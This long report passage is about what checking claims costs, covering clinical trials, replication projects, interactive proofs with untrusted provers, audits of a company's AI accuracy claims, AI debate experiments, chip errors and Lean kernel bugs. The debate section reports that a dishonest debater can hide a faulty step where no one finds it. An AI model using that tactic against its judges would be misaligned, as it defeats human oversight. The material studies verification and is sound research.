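The claim that milkmaids who have had cowpox do not get smallpox has the same form as the claim about all swans. One milkmaid who caught smallpox after cowpox would refute it, but supporting it is harder. Jesty's two dairymaids, who had stayed well while nursing smallpox patients, were weak evidence. If an unprotected nurse has a 60% chance of catching the disease, two unprotected nurses would both escape it 16% of the time.

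The later smallpox inoculation of Jesty's two sons was stronger evidence. If such an inoculation produces a reaction in 95% of unprotected people, the chance that two unprotected boys would both fail to react is 1 in 400. The 60% and 95% figures are illustrative, but deliberate exposure provides more evidence per person than nursing does, because almost everyone without protection reacts to it.

Even a perfect record among milkmaids would not show that cowpox had protected them. They may have lived on remote farms that smallpox rarely reached, or have had smallpox as small children, after which people seldom catch it again. Suppose cowpox protects people in world A, while in world B these other causes produce the same pattern of illness. The total variation distance between the distributions of observations in the two worlds is then 0, however many milkmaids the verifier observes. To tell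 the worlds apart, someone has to intervene, for instance by giving cowpox to people chosen at random from a larger group and then inoculating the whole group with smallpox. Random choice ensures that only chance can make those given cowpox differ beforehand from the rest. A verifier who already knows what determines who catches cowpox can sometimes do without the experiment, but that knowledge also depends on observation.

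Refuting the claim is harder than Popper's asymmetry suggests. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, materials and conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or one of these assumptions is wrong. When people caught smallpox after an apparent case of cowpox, Edward Jenner answered that they had had "spurious" cowpox. His answer was reasonable, because other infections do cause similar sores on cows' udders. But if the only sign of true cowpox is that the patient later resists smallpox, no case of smallpox could refute the claim.

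Experiments on cowpox had the same problem. In 1799 William Woodville tried it on patients at London's Smallpox Hospital, and many of them broke out in pustules that looked like smallpox. Most likely, smallpox had contaminated his material or his patients. If so, the pustules were no evidence against cowpox.

### What real checks cost

Pivotal trials, which regulators rely on when they approve a drug, are among the most expensive routine checks of a single claim. In *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials*, Moore, Heyward and colleagues examined 225 pivotal trials behind the 101 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2015 to 2017. Using the drug industry's cost-estimating software, they estimated a median cost of $19 million per trial and $41,413 per patient. These figures exclude the cost of the drug itself and the sponsor's costs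 of designing and monitoring the trial.

Other estimates are higher. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives a range of $30 million to $150 million per trial. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* found published medians from $19 million to $200 million for phase III trials, the large late-stage trials that usually serve as pivotal ones. Phase III trials are also slow. *From Signal to Certainty*, an article on trials of drugs for chronic lung disease, reports that they enrol about 630 patients and last 38 months on average.

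The number of patients has the largest effect on the price. At the median cost per patient, the blood-pressure trial described earlier would cost roughly $12 million with its 280 patients, and $47 million with the 1,130 needed to detect an effect half as large. Even a trial of ordinary size can miss rare harms. The median trial in Moore and colleagues' sample had 495 patients. If half of them take the drug and it causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that no such reaction will occur during the trial.

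Repeating a trial makes a false positive less likely but roughly doubles the cost. Prasad and Makary, writing as FDA officials, calculate that a useless drug passes one trial 250 times in 10,000 and two trials only 6 times in 10,000. Requiring two trials also rejects more good drugs. If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, an effective drug passes both only 64% of the time. Their article announced that the FDA would by default require one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works in the body. They argue that further trials give false comfort if the design is poor, for example if the control group receives a substandard treatment. Duhem's point applies here too, because two trials that share a false assumption can both give the wrong result. This is a reason to design trials well, but a second well-designed trial still protects against chance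 results.

Finding the structure of one protein by experiment costs much less. The US branch of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such structures, has estimated that redetermining one would cost about $100,000 on average. The work can take weeks to years, depending largely on how readily the protein forms crystals or otherwise stays still enough to image.

Repeating a laboratory experiment in biology is cheaper still, but often fails for practical reasons. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative set out to have three laboratories repeat each of 60 experiments that used common methods, such as a standard maze test of anxiety in rodents. eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the organisers, gives the budget as about $208,000. That is roughly $1,450 for each of the 143 replications that produced data, though it probably leaves out much of what the laboratories contributed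 themselves.

The organisers tried to determine whether a replication failed because of its method or because the original claim was wrong. A committee read reports that left out the results and judged whether each replication had followed its protocol properly. Almost a third did not pass. Among the rest, the success rate ranged from 15% to 45%, depending on which of five criteria the organisers used. Even with the observations, people had to decide what would count as confirming the original finding.

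The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology spent more and took longer. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report a cost of about $53,000 per experiment. It took an average of 197 weeks, or nearly four years, to go from choosing a paper to having the replication study accepted, and laboratory work took up 90 of those weeks. The pilot replication scheme described in NIH Common Fund's *Replication Prize FAQs* allows only one year, and the agency expects this limit to rule out most studies of monkeys and other primates.

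The cancer project planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50. One it did not complete was meant to test the claim that killing certain blood-vessel cells makes brain tumours shrink. The team first had to produce tumour cells, at least 80% of which carried a working copy of an added gene. They gave up after many attempts, despite trying new cells and getting advice from the original authors. They never tested the claim, so their failure did not refute it. Szabo likewise warns that a failed replication may reveal only an omitted variable or a badly described protocol.

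Scientists can also pick which assumption to blame once they have seen the result. Before the team repeated an experiment on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, reviewers did not object to the use of somewhat different cell lines. When the expected effect did not appear, reviewers suggested the cell lines as the reason. They may have been right, but finding out would take another experiment.

Much of the delay came from preparing the experiments rather than running them. None of the 193 original descriptions was complete enough to work from, so the replicators had to ask the original authors for details, and often for cells and other materials. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and for 32% they gave no help or never replied. Even though the replicators were not taking the authors' word for the results, they needed the authors' help to check them.

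## How much an untrusted helper can reduce the observations needed

Complexity theorists have studied idealised versions of the cancer replicators' situation, asking how many observations a verifier can save with help from a prover who may lie. The saving ranges from nearly all of the observations to none, depending on the claim.

### Two balls and a colour-blind verifier

In the example that the reader gave Wentworth, a verifier who cannot tell red from green holds two balls that look identical to them. A prover claims that the balls differ in colour. The verifier shows the prover the balls, one in each hand, then hides them and secretly flips a coin, swapping the balls only if it lands heads. The verifier then shows the balls again and asks the prover whether they were swapped.

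A prover who sees the colours answers correctly every time. If the balls are the same, both outcomes of the coin flip look alike, so a bluffer can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

The two-worlds argument does not rule this out, because a liar can no longer copy the honest prover, whose answers depend on seeing a difference that does not exist in the liar's world. The verifier also makes a real observation by checking whether the answers match coin flips that the prover could not see. This tests whether the prover can see the difference. The test fails if the prover can learn the flips some other way, for example by seeing the swap in a mirror.

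The verifier learns only that the balls differ in some way the prover can detect, which might be a scratch rather than colour. The verifier also doesn't learn which ball is red, because the prover could call the green one red in every round.

The game also cannot show that the balls are identical. An honest prover could support that claim only by failing to tell them apart, and a dishonest prover who can tell them apart could fail on purpose.

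### Showing that two distributions differ

The same game works when the difference is only statistical. Canonne and colleagues apply it to a seller who wants to convince a customer that a dataset is not just noise. More exactly, the claim is that the records come from a distribution far from some known reference, such as the uniform distribution, in which all outcomes are equally likely. Each round has three steps:

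1. The customer secretly flips a coin.
2. On heads the customer draws a random record from the dataset, by a route the seller does not control. On tails the customer draws one from the reference.
3. The customer sends the record to the seller, who guesses where it came from.

The seller's best strategy is to answer "dataset" whenever the record is more likely in the dataset than in the reference. Let *S* be the set of such records, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that a draw from the dataset and a draw from the reference, respectively, land in *S*. The seller is right with probability *p* after heads and 1 − *q* after tails, which averages to (1 + *p* − *q*)/2. Since *p* − *q* is the total variation distance *d* between the two distributions, the seller is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2.

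At a distance of 0.5, an honest seller guesses right 75% of the time. A liar whose dataset is pure noise guesses right 50% of the time. Suppose the customer plays 100 rounds and accepts the claim if at least 63 guesses are right. The customer then rejects the honest seller about 0.3% of the time and accepts the liar about 0.6%. Only about 50 of the rounds use a record from the dataset, whether a record can take a hundred values or a billion.

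A variation tests whether two features of the data, such as age and income, are related. The customer takes two records and shows the seller either a true pair, with the age and income from the same record, or a mixed pair, with the age from one record and the income from the other. If the features are unrelated, nobody can tell a mixed pair from a true one.

In another variation, two sellers want to show that their datasets differ, so that a customer has reason to buy both. The customer secretly draws a record from one of the datasets and sends it to both sellers. Each seller reports how common that record is in their own data, without needing to see the other's. The customer then guesses that the record came from the dataset with the higher figure. If the datasets are the same, this guess is right only half the time, whatever the sellers report.

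### Showing that a distribution is uniform

Suppose the prover claims that a distribution over *k* outcomes is uniform, for example that a lottery gives each of its *k* tickets the same chance. Canonne and colleagues credit Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur with a short argument that the verifier needs at least a certain number of samples, even with the prover's help.

If the lottery is fair, the honest prover knows nothing that the verifier doesn't, because everyone knows what a uniform distribution looks like. The verifier can therefore simulate the honest prover and run the protocol alone. By completeness, this simulated run accepts a fair lottery at least two-thirds of the time. If the lottery is far from fair, the simulated prover is one possible dishonest prover, so soundness limits acceptance to at most one-third of the time. The simulation is thus a test of fairness that needs no helper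 and takes no more samples than the original protocol. Statisticians have shown that any such test needs on the order of √*k* samples, so the protocol does too.

For a million tickets this is about 1,000 draws, ignoring constant factors. The number grows with the square root because a verifier who doesn't know which tickets are more likely to win has to look for repeated winners. In 1,000 draws from a fair lottery, the average number of matching pairs is 0.5. If half the tickets never win and the others win twice as often, the average is 1, which is hard to tell from 0.5. After 4,000 draws the averages are 8 and 16, and the difference starts to become easier to detect.

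Without a helper, checking "this lottery is fair" and checking "this lottery is far from fair" both take about √*k* samples for *k* tickets, because the same test settles both claims. With a helper, the second claim takes far fewer samples, but the first still takes about √*k*. A helper does save samples on a looser version of the first claim, in which the verifier must also accept lotteries that are only approximately fair. Checking that version takes on the order of *k*/log *k* samples without a helper, or tens of thousands for a million tickets, and about √*k* with one.

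### Samples and evaluations

So far we have counted only samples. A *sample* is one independent draw from the population or process that a claim is about. Many checks also require *evaluations*. An evaluation finds the true value for one chosen case. In a hospital audit, picking a patient's file at random provides a sample, and having a specialist decide whether the diagnosis was right is an evaluation.

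Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, count samples and evaluations separately. They consider an auditor who checks a company's claim about the average performance of its AI model, for example that it answers 70% of its users' questions correctly. Each real user question collected is one sample, and each model answer graded is one evaluation. The auditor wants to measure the average to within *g*.

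In the simplest protocol, the auditor collects about 1/*g*² questions and sends them to the company. The company grades all the answers and returns the grades. The auditor checks that their average agrees with the claim, then regrades about 1/*g* randomly chosen answers. For a gap of two percentage points, *g* is 0.02, so the auditor collects 2,500 questions but grades only 50 answers.

These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. To move the average by two points, the company must falsify at least 2% of the grades. Fifty random checks would miss all the false grades 36% of the time, and 150 would miss them 5% of the time. The formula that Couteau and colleagues prove for the number of questions is much more conservative. At this gap, it gives nearly 50,000 questions to keep each error probability below one-third.

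Even with the company's help, somebody has to grade about 1/*g*² answers in total, but the company, which wants the certificate, does most of the grading instead of the auditor.

The auditor still needs 1/*g*² samples, no matter how many messages the two sides exchange or how many answers they grade. Couteau and colleagues prove this with a version of the two-worlds argument. If the true figure is 66%, a cheating company can make up its own data to match a world where the figure is 70%, then answer as an honest company in that world would.

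The bound does not hold for averages close to 0 or 100%. The claim that the model never gives a harmful answer is like the claim about white swans. If the model answers about 150 randomly chosen questions without giving a harmful answer, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers is below 2%.

### When a program supplies the samples

The auditor has less work to do if a computer program generates the questions. The program turns a random number, called a seed, into a question, and the same seed always produces the same question. The auditor can choose 2,500 seeds using a short formula and send the formula to the company. The company generates all the questions and grades the answers, while the auditor generates and grades only about 50. Couteau and colleagues also avoid sending the individual grades, which keeps the messages short.

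| Source of the questions | Samples the auditor obtains | Answers the auditor grades | Answers the company grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, no help from the company | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Real users, with the company's help | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 |
| A program both can rerun, with the company's help | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

The last two rows show the difference between verifying computations and verifying claims about the world. Both have the same accuracy, grading and dishonest company, and they differ only in whether the auditor can reproduce any sample on demand. If the company substitutes an easier question for the one that seed 1,712 produces, the auditor can find out by running the program on that seed. Questions from real users have no seed, so if the company supplied them, the auditor could not tell whether it had picked convenient ones. The auditor therefore has to collect all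 2,500 independently.

The program also lets many auditors use the same set of graded answers. The seeds can come from a public lottery held after the company has finalized its model. The company then grades the answers once, and each auditor checks about 50 of them. If the questions come from real users instead, each auditor has to collect a full set or trust somebody else's.

The certificate covers only the questions that the program generates. Couteau and colleagues note that the result carries over to real users only if the program's questions closely resemble theirs, which the protocol does not check. Checking this requires samples from real users.

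Honest graders may also disagree, especially about whether an answer is harmful. Couteau and colleagues allow for this, but their method works only if the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. If the auditor and the company disagree about 5% of answers, the auditor cannot use the method to check an average more precisely than to within ten points.

### Checking that no better model exists

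Someone who pays for a trained model may also want to know whether the seller could have found a better one. In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced *PAC verification* ("probably approximately correct") to study this. The verifier wants a model whose error rate is, with high probability, close to the lowest in some class, such as all decision trees of a certain size. This is harder to check than one model's error rate because it depends on every other model in the class.

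The main technique is to hide questions with known answers among the others. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, describe a general protocol of this kind. Suppose the task is to predict whether a molecule binds to a protein:

1. The buyer tests a small number of random molecules in a laboratory and mixes them with a much larger number of untested ones.
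2. The seller reports whether each molecule binds and proposes a model.
3. The buyer compares the reports with the known results and rejects the seller if any of them differ.
4. The seller proves that no model in the class fits the reported results much better than the proposed one.

The seller cannot tell which molecules the buyer has tested, so lying about more than a few is risky. To get within five percentage points of the best model with 90% confidence, the buyer needs to test about 480 molecules, however large the class is. The final step needs no new observations because the buyer already has the full list of results. The claim about the best fit is then computational, and the seller can prove it with the protocol for delegated computation described earlier.

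This saves evaluations but not samples. The number of untested molecules still grows with the richness of the class, which theorists measure by its *VC dimension*, roughly the largest number of cases that the models in the class can label in every possible way. Saachi Mutreja and Jonathan Shafer proved in 2023 that the number of samples a verifier needs grows at least as fast as the square root of this dimension. Learning the model without help takes a number of samples proportional to the dimension, so for a class of dimension 10,000, a helper can reduce the number of samples by at most a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. The number of tests can stay at 480 only because the protocol puts little weight on how many untested molecules it uses. The protocol also assumes that an honest seller has unlimited computing power, because the seller may have to search through every model in the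 class.

Some savings come from letting the seller choose which cases to examine. Suppose an outcome depends on whether an odd or even number of switches in a hidden group are on, and the recorded outcomes are sometimes wrong. Researchers believe that finding the group from random examples takes an impractical amount of computation when there are many switches, but someone who can choose the switch settings can find it easily. Once the seller names a group, the buyer can estimate how well it predicts the outcome from a modest number of random examples, no matter how many switches there are.

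### Certificates that each user checks on their own data

The protocols above require the seller to answer each buyer's questions. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) lets the seller publish a model with a certificate that anyone can check later. The certificate lists every statistic about the data that the training method used, such as the average error of a draft model. A user estimates the same statistics from their own data and reruns the method with the published values. If the published values agree with the user's estimates, the model is valid for the user's data, even if the seller trained it on a different population.

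Checking takes less data than training because the questions no longer depend on the user's data. During training, each question may depend on earlier answers, so a method can fit accidents of its dataset. With the best known techniques, the amount of data needed to avoid this grows with the square root of the number of questions. A user who has the complete list of questions can check it against one fresh batch of data, whose size grows only with the logarithm of that number. For a million questions, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14. Both figures must be multiplied by the same factor, which depends on the accuracy required, and the comparison ignores constants and some smaller terms.

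The user still needs their own data. A hospital with no patient records cannot tell from the certificate whether the model suits its patients. The guarantee is also weaker for training methods that use random choices, because it then depends on the assumption that the seller has limited computing power.

### Experiments in an untrusted laboratory

A scientist may have to rely on someone else for the experiments themselves. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) imagine Alice, a biologist who wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity. She has to quarantine at home, so Bob, a colleague she doesn't trust, records the results of her experiments. She wants to detect any false results that would spoil her conclusions, and to keep Bob from learning what she discovers or which theories she is considering.

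Alice can do both for some types of relationship, including those that small decision trees describe. She designs experiments that look random to Bob but contain a hidden pattern she can use to extract the answer. To check his reports, she also needs some true results for random molecules from a source that Bob cannot alter. If Bob falsifies results, she will very probably either reject his report or still reach a good model.

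The method relies on the same difficulty as the puzzle about switches. Bob sees what amounts to random examples, and if learning from noisy random examples is as hard as researchers believe, he cannot feasibly work out what Alice is studying. The protection therefore assumes that Bob's computing power is limited. It also assumes that he performs the experiments Alice asked for, because the method guards against false reports but not against changes to the experiments. Bob can still stop Alice from learning anything by sending reports so bad that she rejects them.

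Designing experiments to look random may also be impractical. Canetti and Karchmer point out that some of the molecules a method requires could be unstable or expensive to make.

### Two rival provers

A second prover can reduce the verifier's work much further if at least one of the two is honest. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a researcher who must choose between two models that predict how proteins interact. Finding the true answer for one case can require making and purifying the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope.

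The researcher sends the same cases to both provers and asks for the true answers. If the provers agree on a case, their answer is correct, because one of them is honest. If they disagree, the researcher runs the experiment for one disputed case. The prover who got it wrong is the liar, so the researcher can accept all of the other's answers. One experiment is enough, however many cases there are.

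A single liar could describe an imaginary world without contradiction. Here the honest prover describes the real one, so the researcher can look where the two descriptions conflict. The other evaluations are still necessary, since the honest prover must already know the true answers or be able to find them.

### Finding the cases that matter

Two good models may disagree so rarely that random cases hardly ever show which is better. If they differ on one case in 10,000, the researcher needs about a million random cases to find 100 disagreements. Canetti and colleagues use the provers to find the disagreements directly.

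Their method starts by counting the cases on which the models disagree. Suppose the models disagree on four of eight cases, and a lying prover claims five. The researcher asks how many of the five are in each half of the list. The liar says three are in the first half and two in the second. The rival points out that the first half contains only two.

The researcher now asks how many of cases 1 and 2 the models disagree on, and how many of cases 3 and 4. The liar says one and two, but the true numbers are one and one, so the rival points to the second pair. The liar then has to claim that the models disagree on both case 3 and case 4. The researcher runs both models on case 4 and finds that they agree.

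The liar cannot avoid being caught, because a false total requires a false number for at least one half of the list. Each round halves the list, so it takes about 20 rounds to get from a million cases to one. The sum-check protocol relied on random numbers to catch a false total, whereas this method relies on the rival.

With reliable counts, the researcher can sample disagreements at random by picking a number, say 37, asking the provers for the 37th disagreement and confirming that exactly 36 come before it. If both models make yes-or-no predictions and one makes more than 1.5 times as many errors as the other, the better model is wrong in fewer than 40% of the disagreements. A random sample of 100 disagreements then identifies it at least 97% of the time. The provers supply the true answers for these cases, and the researcher still needs at most one experiment. If errors differ in size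 as well as number, the guarantee is weaker, and the chosen model may have slightly more than three times the error of the better one.

According to Canetti and colleagues, a researcher with a single prover would have to find the true answer for almost every possible case to match this precision.

### What rival provers cannot do

The researcher has to be able to choose which case to evaluate. Suppose two models differ only on a rare protein that makes up 0.1% of cases. One prover answers as if the first model were perfect, and the other as if the second were. A researcher who can order a test of that protein can settle the dispute immediately, while one who receives only random test results has to wait for about 1,000 results on average before the protein appears. Canetti and colleagues prove that a verifier who can't choose cases can't avoid this kind of wait. They prove a similar bound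 for a verifier who can choose cases but has only its own samples to show how common each one is.

The honest prover may also need an enormous amount of computing, because counting every disagreement may require running both models on every possible input. A general shortcut is unlikely, because a fast method for comparing models this precisely could also solve logic problems that researchers believe take exponential time. The prover needs less computing if the researcher tolerates a small fixed error, or if the models have a simple known structure.

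If a single experiment gives the wrong result 10% of the time, a researcher who relies on it trusts the liar 10% of the time and may accept a whole list of false answers. Running the experiment three times independently and taking the majority result reduces the chance of trusting the liar to about 3%.

The most important assumption is that one prover is honest. Two laboratories with the same sponsor could agree on false answers, and the researcher would then never do an experiment. Canetti and colleagues suggest that opposing interests could replace honesty, since each prover gains by exposing the other. A related protocol for checking computations is already used commercially with competing provers.

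### The pixel debate of 2018

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, tested a simple contest of this sort in 2018. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters, both search programs, saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the judge, but could not alter them.

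The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six pixels chosen at random and 88.9% from six chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The judge did not have to trust either debater, because the pixels were genuine observations. A lone debater arguing for a wrong digit could have shown only misleading pixels, but here the opponent could show others in response.

Arguments in words turned out to be harder to judge. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can build a long argument in which nobody, including the honest debater, can find the faulty step. The counting method avoids this problem because the honest prover can always work out which half of the list is wrong.

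Later experiments used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that showing people one written argument for each side did not help them answer. Results improved when debates ran for several rounds and judges could see which quotations came from the story. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after such debates, compared with 60% without any help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of questions the same year, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. Debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could see the text, but the results were mixed when the debaters and the judge had the same information.

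## Whether a checked computation is independent of the physical world

Every method for questioning an untrusted helper depends on the verifier's own computer working correctly. Some philosophers conclude that relying on a computer means relying on an observation, which would make checking a computation empirical. A separate objection is that even a correct result may not be relevant. A proof is about a formal description of a program, a machine or an experiment, and it applies to the real one only if the description is accurate.

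### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by reducing it to 1,834 basic maps, which a computer checked over more than a month. Nobody could read the whole calculation. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this made the theorem empirical knowledge. People believed it partly because they had learned from experience that carefully written programs give true answers, just as they had learned to trust thermometers.

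Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that the same reasoning would make most ordinary proofs empirical. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 on paper relies on their eyesight, their memory of the carried digits, and past evidence that they can multiply. Detlefsen and Luker accepted that calculation brings something empirical into mathematics but denied that this began with computers.

Tyler Burge rejected the conclusion for both paper and computers in 1998. As Duede and Davey explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), his argument starts from memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember proving an intermediate result that morning. She then relies on the reasoning she remembers, not on a theory about how good her memory is. Otherwise mathematical papers would have to include evidence about their authors' memories. Burge holds that people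 may trust memory until they have a reason not to, and that the same goes for a computer carrying out steps they understand. Learning that the computer was faulty would remove the justification, but nobody has to show beforehand that it wasn't. Drawing on Burge, Wong argues that experience gives people access to a computer proof but is not part of what justifies the theorem.

Duede and Davey extend the argument to AI. Suppose a neural network that has never made a mistake reports that all 1,834 maps pass. Nobody knows what steps it took, so the only reason to believe it is its track record, which is empirical evidence. But if an AI system writes out a full proof and a checker accepts it, people understand what the checker did, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. On this view, the Lean community's knowledge of the Riemann hypothesis is a priori, although an AI model wrote most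 of the proof.

The two sides disagree about how to classify the knowledge, but they agree about what could go wrong. This report's verifier most needs Burge's default trust when a prover may have tampered with the computer. Default trust helps least in that case, because anyone who suspects tampering already has a reason for doubt.

In 2000, David Deutsch, Artur Ekert and Rossella Lupacchini went further than Tymoczko. They accepted that mathematical truths hold whatever the laws of nature are, but argued that our knowledge of them depends entirely on our knowledge of physics, because a proof is a physical process. Their main evidence was quantum computing. A quantum computer passes through states that nobody can observe without spoiling the calculation, so it leaves no list of steps to read. Anyone who accepts its answer relies on quantum theory to explain why the machine computes what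 it should.

For some problems, the verifier can check the answer without relying on quantum theory. If a quantum computer factors a large number, for example, multiplying the factors confirms the result. Other quantum computations have no known short certificate, and there the objection is stronger. Even then, the physics involved is about how the computer works, and the same theory applies to any problem the computer is given.

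### How often chips miscalculate

A *silent data corruption* occurs when a chip produces a wrong result without any sign of error. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Google's data centres to estimate that about one chip in 1,000 has a manufacturing defect that causes such errors. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms. Meta (2025) also reports about one device in 1,000, compared with one in a million for errors from causes such as cosmic rays.

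Even defective chips give correct outputs nearly all the time. In Google's tests, the median defective processor gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every seven weeks. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million processor-hours of AI training on graphics processors. They found 18 incidents, or about one per two million hours, and 13 faulty processors. When they ran the same training program 50 times on one faulty processor, one run went wrong.

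Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, explain why such defects escape the manufacturers' tests. On one defective chip, the same instruction with the same inputs can give different results, depending on what else the chip has been doing. Of the defective servers they analysed, only one made errors when they tested a single instruction by itself. The true rates may therefore be higher than the measured ones. Computer Architecture Today points out that these errors are hard to measure because nothing signals that they have occurred.

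### Repeating the check

Suppose a verifier runs an hour-long check on a randomly chosen chip. The chip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being defective, and a typical defective chip has about a 1 in 1,220 chance of producing a wrong output during the hour. The chance that an error affects the check is therefore about 1 in 1.2 million. If the verifier runs the check on two different chips, the chance that both are defective and both produce a wrong output is about 1 in 1.5 trillion.

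Running the check twice on the same chip helps less than running it on two different chips, because a chip that got the first run wrong is defective and may get the second wrong too. In the worst case, the defect makes this check go wrong every time, so repeating it on the same chip is useless. The table gives the chance that every run goes wrong.

| | One run | Two runs on the same chip | Two runs on different chips |
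|---|---|---|---|
| Defective chips err about once every 1,220 hours | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 1.5 billion | 1 in 1.5 trillion |
| Defective chips always get this check wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |

A third chip reduces the worst case to one in a billion. The actual risk of accepting a false claim is lower than these figures, because a random error is more likely to crash the check or make it reject a good proof than to make it accept a bad one.

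The calculation assumes that different chips fail independently. *SiliFuzz* (2021) distinguishes electrical defects, which affect individual chips, from logic bugs, which are mistakes in a chip's design and affect every copy. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced inconsistencies in his work on prime numbers to a logic bug in Intel's Pentium processor. The processor gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 when it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. A thousand Pentiums with the bug would all have given the same wrong answer, but a different make of chip or long division on paper would have exposed the error. A careful verifier therefore repeats the check on chips of different designs.

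### The small trusted core

Chips fail by accident, but a dishonest prover can search for a bug in the checking software and write a proof that exploits it. Proof checkers such as Lean protect against this by keeping the kernel, the part that checks proofs, small. The AI models and search programs that produce a Lean proof can be large and unreliable, because the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells users that the kernel is the only part they need to trust. An error anywhere else should at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects.

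The kernel itself can have bugs, and ordinary testing is a poor way to find them because, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) observes, they tend to lie in places the developer never thought to test. In July 2026 the Lean developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week. Patrick Hulin had found one of them with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), that bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, true or false, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. The recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs prevents this.

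Ramana Kumar found the other bug, which was more serious. The kernel failed to check part of certain definitions, so a proof of a contradiction could pass even under the recommended procedure. Nanoda, the main outside checker, did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, and Lean (2026) reports that Kumar demonstrated a proof that exploited both. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* attributes the kernel's failure to a programming mistake, not to a flaw in the theory behind Lean.

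This is why a verifier can't multiply the failure rates of two checkers as if they were two chips. Two programs with unrelated bugs will rarely both fail on an honest proof, but a prover who knows both bugs can trigger them together. The checkers may also share bugs. According to Lean Kernel Arena, lean4lean, which derives from the official kernel, probably shares some of its bugs.

The verifier does have one lasting advantage, because a formal proof does not change after the prover commits to it. The verifier can check it again next year with a corrected kernel or a checker that nobody has written yet. Kumar's trick stopped working once the developers fixed the two bugs, months before anyone had to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

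### Which device a check depends on

Wentworth was not quite right that checking a computation doesn't require looking at anything in the physical world. Something physical has to multiply 83 by 97, and somebody has to at least look at a screen or a sheet of paper. But it doesn't matter which physical thing is used. A phone, an abacus or a clerk can do the multiplication, anywhere and at any time, and a verifier who doubts one of them can use another.

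A claim about a drug, by contrast, can be checked only by measuring people who took it. Even a perfect blood-pressure monitor can't test the claim if it is used only on other people. The monitor also has to work, so the check requires both a reliable device and access to the right patients.

Evidence that a device is reliable can come from unrelated work. A verifier can test a computer on thousands of sums with known answers and then trust it with a new one. These tests are observations of the computer, and the verifier can make them before anyone has stated the claim to be checked. Testing a blood-pressure monitor can likewise show whether its readings are reliable, but it can't show what a drug does.

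This answer to Tymoczko and Deutsch seems to me to hold, with two limits.

A verifier needs at least one device that the prover doesn't control, because a prover who supplies the only computer can make it display "accepted" for anything. Some claims are also about a particular device, such as "this server ran my program last night" or "the computer in this aircraft will release the brakes on landing". Those claims are empirical, and checking them means examining that server or aircraft.

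### Fetzer's argument about programs

In a passage quoted in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Tony Hoare hoped that proving programs, compilers and hardware correct would let people predict results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". The philosopher James Fetzer disputed this in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that a proof can settle what an algorithm does, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but cannot guarantee the physical events that a program causes when it runs on a machine. He concluded that no method of guaranteeing how programs perform could be completely reliable, even in theory.

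The logician Jon Barwise replied in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that the same is true of all applied mathematics. A theorem about an orbit is strictly about a mathematical model, and it applies to a real satellite as far as the model fits. He thought both Fetzer's critics and many programmers had confused models with the things they represent. But models of computers fit unusually well, because people design the hardware to behave like the model.

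In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Lawrence Paulson argued that Fetzer's point is an objection only to giving up testing altogether. Testing alone is not enough either, because software may work perfectly until one rare combination of inputs makes it fail, whereas a driver can judge from a short trip how a car will handle on a steep hill. A proof can cover all the combinations, and tests can check for overheating, faulty chips and other problems that the proof assumes will not occur.

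Fetzer was right that a claim about what a physical machine will do is empirical. But the assumption that a chip carries out its instructions correctly is the same for every program, so millions of users test it every day. Whether a specification fits its purpose is harder to check, because it differs from one program to the next.

### From requirements to specifications

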